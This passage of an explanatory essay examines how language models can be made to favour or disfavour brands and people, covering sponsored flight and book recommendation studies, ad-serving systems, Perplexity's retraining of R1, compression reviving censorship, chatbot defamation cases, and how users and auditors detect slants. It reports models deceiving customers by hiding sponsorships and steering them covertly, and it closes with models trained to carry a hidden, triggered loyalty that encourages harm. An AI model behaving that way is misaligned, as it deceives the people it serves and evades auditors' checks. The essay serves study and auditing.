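| Described it more favourably, once mentioned | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Hid the sponsorship, once mentioned | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Promoted a tutoring service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
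| Promoted a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

The 94% that the paper's summary gives for GPT-5.1 is its highest result, for poorer customers when the model reasoned first. The average over all four conditions is 88%. (The paper isn't always consistent. Its text gives Claude 4.5 Opus 28% and 50% for bringing up the flight, well below the figures in its own table.)

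On average, models hid the price in 21% of cases and the sponsorship in 65%. Most of the high rates for hiding the price came from older models such as GPT-3.5, although the newer Qwen 3 Next still hid it 24% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about cost, flight time or stops, so a customer could have checked every stated fact without learning that the airline was a sponsor.

### Richer customers got worse advice

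The prompt also described the customer's job and reason for travelling. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon going to a concert, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer, such as a warehouse worker with a family emergency. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 65% and 8%. Reasoning before answering tended to widen the gap.

To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues then varied the customer's savings and the site's commission. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

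$$P=\sigma\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

where $c_n$ and $c_s$ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth, and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A larger $\beta$ means that the model gives more weight to the cost to the customer, and a larger $\gamma$ means that it gives more weight to the commission. The constant $\alpha$ is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. With flights at $600 and $1,350, the fraction is −0.75 for a customer with $1,000 and only −0.0075 for one with $100,000.

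Most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. GPT-4o with reasoning, for example, had a $\beta$ of 0.90 for wealth and a $\gamma$ of 0.07 for commission after the researchers put both on a common scale. Maier and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed it. These models seem to have followed a vague request to favour sponsors when the customer could afford it, rather than maximizing the site's income.

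### Whether the models only followed instructions

A fair objection is that the website told the models to favour its sponsors, so their recommendations may not reflect any underlying sentiment toward those brands. Few people would conclude that a shop assistant secretly prefers the brand on promotion because she recommends it when the shop asks her to.

The objection is right about the 83%. Grok's preference came from the system prompt, and Grok would have favoured whichever airlines the prompt named, so the study isn't evidence that the weights favour any company. The study also tested only prompting.

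It explains the other results less well. The prompts didn't tell the models to hide the sponsorship or to treat neurosurgeons and warehouse workers differently. In the payday loan test, the prompt asked for promotion only when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned the lenders under that instruction, while every other model tested promoted them at least 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in over 90% of trials even when the prompt also told them to act only in the customer's interests. A model's training therefore affects how far an operator's prompt can push it to favour a sponsor.

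The repeat study supports the main finding but shows that some of the numbers depend on which model judges the replies. Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten downloadable models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o judged these replies, as it did in Wu and colleagues' study. When a smaller OpenAI model judged the same replies, the average rose to 71%. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship varied even more. It was 33% of replies with GPT-4o as the judge and 5% with an open-weight model.

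Both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 100 of their trials, according to a keyword search that would also count warnings against payday loans. The team says such errors made up less than 2%, but it checked only 30 replies, too few to establish that. It also says it closely reproduced the original intercept for GPT-3.5 (0.81 against 0.86), but the similarity looks like a coincidence. The team's 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, whereas the original figures appear to be probabilities.

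### Why prompts and auctions are easier to sell

A developer that wanted to sell favourable answers could prompt the model to favour sponsors or change its weights so that it does. Prompts are much easier to manage, because the developer only has to delete a line when a sponsor's contract ends. Prompting needn't reduce quality much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads reduced their performance by about 2% on some benchmarks.

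In ChatGPT's ad system, a custom language model infers what the user wants from the conversation, and the system then runs an auction and places an ad, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The auction sets a price for the ad, and Orvane can bid only on conversations about kettles. If Orvane pays per click, both it and OpenAI can calculate what it owes by counting the clicks.

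A slant in the weights produces nothing comparable to count. Suppose a million shoppers ask an assistant about kettles each month, and a slant raises the share who buy from Orvane from 5% to 6%. At $10 profit per kettle, the slant is worth $100,000 a month to Orvane. But Orvane can't tell whether the slant, a good review or a rival's recall caused the increase. To find out, the developer would have to give some shoppers an unslanted copy of the model, which means withholding part of what Orvane bought.

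Changing a model's weights is also a poor way to favour a large number of sponsors. ChatGPT's advertisers change all the time. Digiday reports that one tracking firm counted 1,082 brands in June 2026 and 6,333 in August. Two rival kettle makers can win different ad auctions within the same minute, but a lasting edit can't make the model prefer each over the other. The ConvSent results suggest that edits interfere with one another as they accumulate.

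A developer could avoid some of the delay by storing the slant toward each sponsor in a separate low-rank add-on and loading it only for relevant questions. That would make weights almost as easy to switch as prompts. But the developer would still have to train and test every add-on, and the software that chose between them would leave a record of which sponsors were paying.

### Training models to carry advertising

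Researchers are already training models to include advertising. *LLM-Auction* (2025), from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, combines the ad auction with the training. It uses preference alignment to move the model toward answers that score well on a mix of advertiser value and user experience. The trained model then carries out the auction as it writes, without extra computing for each answer, and sponsors pay what they bid. The group tested this in a simulation scored by a language model, so the results don't show that Alibaba has used such a model with shoppers.

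*NaiAD* (2026) provides 59,000 answers with embedded ads and reports that models fine-tuned on them learned strategies for fitting ads into useful replies. This training seems to teach models to place ads in general rather than to favour one brand. Such a model could still write a smoother sales pitch for any sponsor named in its prompt.

Other designs leave the weights unchanged, partly for the reasons above. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, argue that fine-tuning ties a model to a fixed catalogue of ads, so the operator must retrain it whenever the catalogue changes. (They are promoting a competing method.) Their system matches the user's question to relevant ads and then watches the text as the model writes. Once the model has begun a sponsor's name by itself, the system raises the probability of finishing it:

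$$P'(v)\propto P(v)\,e^{b}$$

for each token $v$ that continues the name, where $b$ is the strength of the push. If the next piece of the name had a 20% chance, a push of 2 raises it to about 65%. A small trained controller sets $b$, and its training rewards completed brand names while penalizing large changes to the model's predictions. The system also stores billing information with each name, so it can charge for a completed mention. This solves much of the pricing problem, although it charges for appearing in an answer and not for being praised in it.

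*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) comes closer to selling sentiment. It reports that different brands activate largely separate groups of neurons inside a model, and proposes that advertisers bid on how many neurons the operator will adjust for them. Adjusting more neurons makes the intervention stronger, and the price rises to discourage aggressive interventions. If the separation holds, an intervention for Orvane would have little effect on its rivals. The proposal covers single answers and leaves longer conversations for later work. *PILA* (2026), by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, instead uses a separate model to rewrite a finished answer with an ad in it. This works even for a business with only API access to the main model.

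None of these projects is known to have involved selling a slant in a model's weights, and there seems to be no public record of anyone doing so.

### When a seller might still choose the weights

Changing the weights makes more sense for a single, long-term principal. A developer that wants its assistant to favour its own products doesn't have to bill anyone or undo the change when a short contract ends. The same could be true of a parent company, a large investor or an exclusive partner. Such a principal may also value the secrecy of a weight change most.

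A slant in the weights may also be harder for users to cancel. Maier and colleagues found that one extra sentence from the customer, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, cut sponsored recommendations in the downloadable models from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut them to 2.4%, so the table probably made little difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that trained-in political leanings can be harder to counter, but nobody has run the same comparison on a brand. A shopper who asks for the cheapest kettle would probably still get it, but one who asks for the most reliable kettle has no such simple rule to give the model.

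### Rules on hidden advertising

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A business can mislead consumers by leaving out a fact. Wu and colleagues suggest that the hidden sponsorships in their tests could break these rules.

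They also cite the Commission's 2020 complaint against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The Commission alleged that the site presented its rankings as objective while selling places in them. An assistant that recommends Orvane because Orvane paid, and tells shoppers that the advice is impartial, would be doing much the same thing. OpenAI's promise adds to its legal risk, because secretly selling favourable answers would make that public statement about its product false.

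The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose any paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, so the rule could cover a chatbot's list of kettles. A single recommendation in the middle of a long conversation is less obviously a search result.

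The EU's ranking rule depends on payment, so it applies more clearly to sponsorship than to a developer favouring its own products. Neither the directive nor Section 5 exempts a slant stored in a model's weights, although an investigator would find the slant harder to prove than an instruction in a system prompt.

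## When changing sentiment is a correction

Orvane might have an honest reason to want an assistant's answers changed. Suppose the assistant tells shoppers that the handles on Orvane's kettles melt, but another company made the kettles with that fault. Retraining the model to drop the claim would raise Orvane's sentiment score, just as paid praise would.

A correction is a change that brings a model's treatment of an entity closer to what the evidence and consistent standards support. In terms of scores, if $s^*(e)$ is the score that the evidence would justify for entity $e$, a change is a correction when

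$$\left|\bar s_{\text{after}}(e)-s^*(e)\right|<\left|\bar s_{\text{before}}(e)-s^*(e)\right|$$

As before, an auditor can only estimate $s^*$. The inequality also permits overshooting. If Orvane deserves a score of 0.10 and retraining moves its score from −0.30 to 0.25, the error shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15, but the model is now too favorable. An auditor also needs to read the answers, because a developer could replace one false claim with another without changing the score.

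Anyone who calls a change a correction makes four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the old answers were faulty, that the developer knows what to change, that the change affects the fault and little else, and that someone can check the result.

### Retraining DeepSeek's R1

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. The original often refused questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the government's position. eWeek reports that Perplexity said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with this behavior, which could affect business questions as well as political ones. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a question about what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

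Perplexity began with about 300 topics known to be censored in China. It built a classifier to recognize questions about them, gathered 40,000 prompts that it had permission to use, and trained R1 further on factual answers. The original answers were plainly faulty where R1 refused to describe a documented event. Faults in other answers are harder to show, because a difference from Western models isn't an error in itself. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed from those of other models, but most of those models were Western, and the study acknowledges that a different comparison group could give different results.

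Perplexity knew which topics it wanted to change, but that doesn't show where the behaviour came from. In the same study, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ from the other models in this way, so some of the difference may have come from how DeepSeek ran its own service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned, with filters added on top. Retraining cannot change those filters or anything else outside the weights.

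To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 questions in several languages and had people and language models judge how likely the model was to evade them or give a sanitized answer. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the download, that the model remained fully uncensored and performed as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity was testing its own product, and the reasoning benchmarks would not detect a change in what the model says about, for example, Japan or the United States.

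A test by Microsoft, which made its own retrained version of R1, supports the claim that R1 1776 answers questions. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report that R1 1776 answered 99.1% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, compared with 99.3% for Microsoft's version and fewer than half for the original R1. But Microsoft's version scored about 1.3 times as high for satisfaction, which the team attributes to R1 1776 giving "templated" replies that were factual but sometimes not very relevant. Microsoft had a product to promote, and an internal model gave the scores. That model followed guidelines about relevance, so a relevant but one-sided answer could have scored well.

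Microsoft's version combined the correction with other changes. The company trained it on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and another 110,000 about safety and when to refuse. In Microsoft's tests, the model produced less than half as much harmful content as the original. It also declined to print the lyrics of "Piano Man", which both R1 and R1 1776 had supplied. Microsoft intended the added caution, but a business that wanted only the political correction had to accept it too.

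### What returned after compression

Companies often compress a model before deploying it, to save memory and computing time. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared uncompressed and 8-bit copies of the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the uncompressed copy answered, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. When asked to explain the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy apologized and declined, while the uncompressed copy described the protests and the crackdown.

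The team used an automated search, rather than a fixed list of questions, to keep looking for new subjects that the model might refuse, and checked each one with several ordinary requests. On a model whose safety training data was public, this search found more than 80% of the topics that the developer had trained the model to refuse. The search could therefore find refusals that Perplexity's own list might have missed, although the compressed copy also failed on some of the most obvious subjects.

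The problem had reached users. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model during development but ran the compressed one in its live service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

It isn't clear why compression brought the refusals back. Rounding may have made the changes from retraining much coarser rather than simply erasing them. Suppose the compressed format allows values 0.008 apart, and retraining raised every weight by 0.002. After rounding, about one weight in four moves by 0.008 and the rest don't move, so the average change is still 0.002. A behaviour that depends on many small, coordinated changes might be lost this way, even if the model keeps its general abilities. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

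The result of retraining a model can therefore be checked only by testing the form that people use. On the same day in March 2025, someone could have found that the correction had succeeded in the downloadable file but failed in the service.

### Whether one slant replaced another

Critics soon accused Perplexity of exchanging Chinese propaganda for American propaganda. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes the model as "swapping one form of censorship for another". On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, FICON-Team claimed in *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China* that the model was harsher on China than ChatGPT. In a separate discussion there, *Ethical Issue(s)*, one user did not object to removing censorship but thought the name, a reference to the year of the American Declaration of Independence, turned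 the model into nationalist propaganda. None of these critics reports testing the model, and its name is weak evidence of how it answers.

A better argument is that Perplexity chose its topics because the Chinese government censors them, so the new training taught the model to be frank about China's most embarrassing subjects and not necessarily about anyone else's. The model could therefore hold China to a stricter standard even if each answer were accurate. This depends on whether R1 was already frank about other countries. It seems to have been about as frank as other models about the United States, since *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant difference between R1 and the other models on 100 sensitive questions about that country.

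The charge is weakest for documented events. A model that describes the 1989 Tiananmen killings instead of refusing to discuss them reflects the evidence better, regardless of who benefits. The charge is stronger for disputes about status or values, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. That question is partly about law and political legitimacy, so a model that replaces Beijing's answer with Washington's isn't obviously more accurate. A fair answer would describe who governs Taiwan, who claims it, and on what grounds.

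The independent evidence on content suggests that some answers changed too little. In early 2025, the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried Perplexity's free version of R1 1776. In English, it handled most of the contentious topics with more nuance than the original model. In Chinese, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. These tests were few and informal, and compression may have affected them because they were made before Perplexity fixed its live service. But the compressed copy that Rager and colleagues tested refused in both English and Chinese, so compression doesn't easily explain a difference between the languages.

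Rager and colleagues measured only refusals, so a model would pass their test even if it answered every question by praising the Chinese government or criticizing it unfairly. To find out whether R1 1776 has a new slant, someone would need to ask it and the original model about comparable abuses and territorial disputes involving several countries, then compare the facts and tone of their answers. No such comparison seems to have been published.

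Correcting one model also doesn't correct other models that inherited the fault. The China Media Project found Beijing's position on Taiwan in a model that the American company Bespoke Labs had trained from R1. It also found no sign that Nvidia had changed the copy of R1 it offered to businesses.

### False statements about named people

Some faults are easier to identify because recognizing them doesn't require choosing between political standards. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025).

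The privacy organization noyb (2025) complained about OpenAI to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, citing the European Union's rule that personal data must be accurate. The organization asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model to remove inaccurate results. It is unclear whether the authority has reached a decision.

By then ChatGPT had stopped making the accusation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb linked this to an update that let ChatGPT search the internet when someone asked about a person. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes a test in which a news site asked the same question and got cautious details about people with similar names. But noyb and Holmen feared that the false information remained in the model.

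They had reason to worry, because if the claim is still in the weights, it could return in a product built on the same model without search. But the model may never have stored the claim. A model with no information about a person can invent a different story each time, which leaves the developer no single false claim to remove. Asking the question many times with search off would help distinguish these cases. If the murders came up repeatedly, the developer could target that claim, but if the crimes varied, it would need to train the model to say when it has no information about someone.

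In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million, alleging that its chatbot Bard had invented accusations of sexual assault and linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Google replied that most of the claims concerned false output from Bard that it had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land. Google didn't say in that reply whether it had retrained the model, blocked the answers or changed something else.

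On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. Her decision lets the claims go forward but does not decide whether Google is liable. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. It also explains why Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect a company when its own AI generates the statement.

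Starbuck also claims, with the chatbot as his source, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Adams declined to rule out the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's output is very weak evidence of a slant, since a model that can invent an assault can also invent an account of its own training. But a lawsuit can require a company to produce internal records that an outside auditor normally can't see, and those records would be a much better place to look for evidence that someone at Google had trained the model against Starbuck.

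### Blocking a name at the output

A company that needs to quickly stop a false statement about someone can block the person's name instead of retraining the model. In 2024, for example, ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Such a filter is easy to add and remove, and nobody has to find the fault in the weights.

A name filter is a poor correction, though, because it hides true statements along with false ones and affects everyone who shares the name. A filter on "Orvane" would stop the assistant from repeating the false story about melting handles, but it would also stop a shopper from learning that the kettles have a good warranty. The model might still repeat the story when the company is described without its name, as "the kettle maker that used to be Pell & Sons". Someone who really was convicted of a crime might even want such a filter, since an empty answer is more favourable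 to them than an accurate one.

| Change | What the user gets | What may remain wrong | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A different answer, which the developer hopes is true | Indirect questions, compressed versions and older copies | Names and topics with similar internal features |
| Adding web search | An answer based on current pages | The model's answer when search is off | Anyone about whom the pages are wrong |
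| Blocking the name | A missing or unfinished answer | Everything in the weights | Everyone with the same name |

Unlike a filter or search, retraining can remove the fault from copies people download, but it is the hardest of the three to target precisely. The RippleEdits results showed that changing a fact under someone's usual name often left answers unchanged when a question described the same person indirectly. A sensible company might filter out the false claim at once, add search, and retrain later if the model still made the claim in tests with search off. After retraining, it would have to remember to remove the filter.

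### Reducing a preference for a brand

Bias about a brand is often a preference that the facts don't justify, rather than a false statement that can be deleted. The most direct recent test of correcting such a preference used a model that judges how well an ad matches a search. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked at Microsoft with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on 700,000 labelled pairs of searches and ads. They replaced the advertiser's name in 2,000 retail ads with each of six retailers' names and changed nothing else. The model's judgements changed with the name, and one well-known company, which the paper calls Retailer A, generally did better than the others.

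They then tried two changes to the training data. Changing the balance of labels among Retailer A's examples reduced its advantage, but removing some of its examples at random did not. Suppose, for example, that 900 of Retailer A's 1,000 training ads are labeled "relevant", compared with 600 of every 1,000 for other retailers. The model can learn to treat the name as a sign of relevance. If the developer removes half of Retailer A's ads at random, about 450 of the remaining 500 are still labeled relevant, so the name is as useful a clue as before. If the developer instead removes relevant ads until they make up 60% of Retailer A's total, the name no longer helps predict the label.

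This treats the overrepresentation of good labels as a fault, but Retailer A may write better ads. If it does, a model that learned to associate its name with good ads was using accurate information. Wang and colleagues' name swap tests the same ad under every name, so the quality of the writing can't explain a difference between names.

Hiding company names altogether was a cruder remedy. It lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on searches aimed at a company, but made little difference on other searches. Someone looking for Orvane wants ads from Orvane, which the model can't identify if the name is hidden. The researchers recommend deciding when to hide names based on the purpose of the search. They saw no overall loss of accuracy when they hid names from GPT-4o, but ran that experiment only once.

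Rebalancing works when the developer can identify and count the cause in the data. The brand preferences that Parikh traced to preference training would be much harder to correct this way, because the favoured brands hardly appeared in the data. A developer could delete the three preferred answers that named them and expect almost no change. The developer would probably have to add new comparisons or replace the models that judge the answers, and then check whether the model had begun to favour other brands.

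Instructions can also reduce a preference without retraining, but they don't always remove it. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a warning in the prompt recovered up to 21% of accuracy where bias had most harmed GPT-4o's recommendations. In the main study of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT's answers differed by 6.3 standard deviations between prompts that gave its true identity and prompts that gave a false one. The gap was still 3.7 and 3.8 standard deviations in two follow-ups that told the model to be neutral.

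The recommender study also tested fine-tuning on only 50 examples, and warns that people could use similar techniques to install a preference. The method works the same way whether or not the sentiment it changes is a fault. A developer who mistakes a deserved reputation for bias will train the model to ignore evidence, and the training may appear to have worked perfectly.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes BiasEdit, a method for reducing social stereotypes by changing a small part of a model's weights. BiasEdit aims to make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally probable while leaving neutral sentences alone. The study reports that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse. It covers groups of people, so it is only indirect evidence about brands. Equal probability would also be the wrong goal for two kettle makers if one sells kettles that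 leak. For named entities, the developer needs a target based on facts, and most of the effort goes into establishing those facts.

### Paying to have a false criticism removed

Now suppose Orvane pays a developer to remove the story about melting handles. Considered alone, the change is a correction, because the story is false regardless of the payment, and a shopper who no longer hears it has a more accurate picture of Orvane's kettles.

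A correction can still give Orvane an advantage if other companies have the same problem. For example, if ten kettle makers, including Orvane, all deserve a score of 0.12 but a different false story lowers each one to 0.02, none has an advantage. If Orvane then pays for a correction, its score rises to 0.12 while the others stay at 0.02, and the matched comparison shows a slant of 0.10 in Orvane's favour where there was none before. The unfairness lies in the nine false stories that remain, but Orvane's was corrected first because Orvane paid.

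A company also has little reason to report mistakes that flatter it. Suppose a model makes ten errors about Orvane, five too harsh and five too kind, and each shifts its sentiment score by 0.02, so they cancel out. If Orvane pays to remove the five harsh ones, every change replaces a falsehood with the truth, but the overall score ends up 0.10 too favourable. By the definition above, none of these removals is a correction, because each one moves the score further from what the evidence supports.

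A developer that can sell corrections also earns more by leaving errors in place until somebody pays, and small companies and private individuals such as Holmen would wait longest. Charging for a faster investigation would be less harmful than charging for a favourable result, but customers who paid for speed would probably expect a favourable result too.

A practical test is whether the developer would make the same change for free for anyone with the same evidence. When the developer accepts Orvane's complaint, it should also check the model's other claims about Orvane, including the flattering ones, and look for the same kind of false story about rival kettle makers. If Orvane's contract covers only criticism of Orvane, the company is buying an advantage, even if all the criticism removed is false.

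## Whether users and auditors can notice a slant

Suppose that 40% of an assistant's answers about Orvane are negative and that nothing about its kettles justifies this. A shopper who asks one question has a 40% chance of getting a negative answer. If she asks five, and the answers vary independently, the chance that at least one is negative is

$$1-(1-0.4)^5\approx 0.92$$

The user will probably encounter the slant, but she has nothing to compare it with. If the assistant is negative in 10% of its answers about similar kettle makers, someone who asks five questions about one of them still has a 41% chance of reading at least one complaint.

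### What shoppers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so quality can't explain why an assistant would favour them. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some of the groups that talked to a model, it had instructions to promote the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

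| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot was openly persuasive reported bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured (80.1%), so the main difficulty was suspecting the chatbot was biased.

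One reason may be that the models played down the alternatives as well as promoting the sponsored books. They added caveats to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions, while the descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two patterns predicted people's choices better than any kind of praise did, though this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't vary them separately. Outright false claims were rare. An assistant could give Orvane a warm paragraph and each rival one dull sentence, and a shopper who checked every fact might find no errors.

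Open persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, but hidden persuasion raised it by only 14. Someone who wants to keep a slant secret may therefore have to give up more than half of its effect.

People who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that labels don't work, because a rough calculation from the published error margins puts the true effect anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, and the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. A more striking result is that many people who had seen the labels still failed to identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them with what the chatbot was telling them.

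Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Most people evidently didn't feel badly cheated, but only a cheap book and an eleven-minute task were at stake. A shopper who learned that she had paid twice as much for a kettle might react differently.

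### Noticing doesn't cancel the effect

People noticed more often in an older experiment with only two products. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues told a GPT-4 shopping assistant to steer people subtly toward one of the two products (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). About 61% noticed, perhaps because a favourite is easier to spot among two products than in a large catalogue, or because some people suspect any shopping assistant. Reversing the direction of the steering changed about 36% of the choices, which were hypothetical. The steering still affected people who had noticed it, but less strongly.

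*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in politics. In the study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure policies and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which a hidden prompt had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved 5.5% of the budget to veterans and took 5.7% away from education. Of the participants given a partisan version, 54% recognized its bias, but the study found no significant evidence that recognizing the bias reduced its influence. In the budget task, the partisan and neutral versions used similar persuasive techniques, so a reader watching for pushy language would have had little to notice. The versions differed in what they emphasized, with the conservative one talking more about safety and security.

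These comparisons can't establish the effect of noticing a bias. A stronger push is both easier to notice and more persuasive, so people who noticed may have faced more steering than people who didn't, which could hide a real benefit of noticing. The bias was also a general political lean, from a model now several generations old. A better test would randomly choose who learns about the bias, as Salvi and colleagues did with a warning and labels.

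Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they can notice a slant. *Ads that Talk Back* put advertisements inside chatbot answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising, and only 35.2% felt able to tell which parts were ads. Roughly half of those asked about the icon that marked sponsored content hadn't seen it.

In all four experiments, the slant came from instructions or inserted advertisements. Readers see only the text, so a slant should be just as hard to notice if a model with changed weights produced the same text. Nobody seems to have tested whether people notice the slant in a model whose weights were changed to favour a named brand.

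A shopper who suspects a slant could open a new conversation and ask the same questions about a rival company. But she would need about 30 answers about each company to tell a 40% rate of negative answers from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence. She could more easily give the assistant a rule that leaves less room for favouritism. Maier and colleagues tested a request for the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked without the customer having to detect a slant.

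### How many answers an auditor needs

An auditor can ask far more questions than a shopper. If the true share of negative answers is $p_1$ for Orvane and $p_2$ for a matched company, the number of answers needed about each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm, and $z_{\beta}$ on how often she wants to catch a real difference. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. To tell 20% from 10%, the calculation is

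$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16+0.09)}{0.1^2}\approx 196$$

or about 200 answers for each company.

That is enough if the auditor already suspects Orvane. If she screens 10,000 names and accepts a 5% false alarm rate for each, about 500 will look slanted even if none is. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises $z_{\alpha}$ from 1.96 to 4.57 and the number of answers needed to about 730 for each name. The number of answers needed depends mostly on the size of the difference, because halving the difference quadruples $n$.

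| Share of negative answers, matched name and target | Answers per name, one suspect | Answers per name, 10,000 names screened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 30 | 110 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 730 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 14,300 |

At 730 answers each, 10,000 names require 7.3 million answers, assuming that every name also serves as the match for another. Screening in two rounds requires fewer. The auditor could collect 200 answers per name, keep the names that look slanted, and test those again on fresh answers. The names kept would include about 500 that look slanted by chance, along with any real cases. Because the second round involves only about 500 tests, 560 answers each for a suspect and its match are enough, and the total falls to about 2.6 million. But a real slant has to pass both tests, each of which catches it 80% of the time, so the auditor finds only 64% of real slants.

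These numbers also assume that each answer brings new information. If the auditor asks 20 questions 10 times each, the ten answers to one question will resemble each other, and the 200 answers are worth fewer. With $m$ repeats and a correlation of $r$ between answers to the same question, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.3$, the 200 answers are worth only 54. It is better to write 200 different questions than to repeat a few.

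The facts may explain a significant difference, so the difference alone does not establish a slant. The calculation also depends on the slant appearing in answers to ordinary questions about the company.

### A loyalty that ordinary questions don't reveal

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician, but only in conversations with a user whose extreme views would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. In those conversations, the models encouraged the user to go ahead with serious harm. In all others, they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

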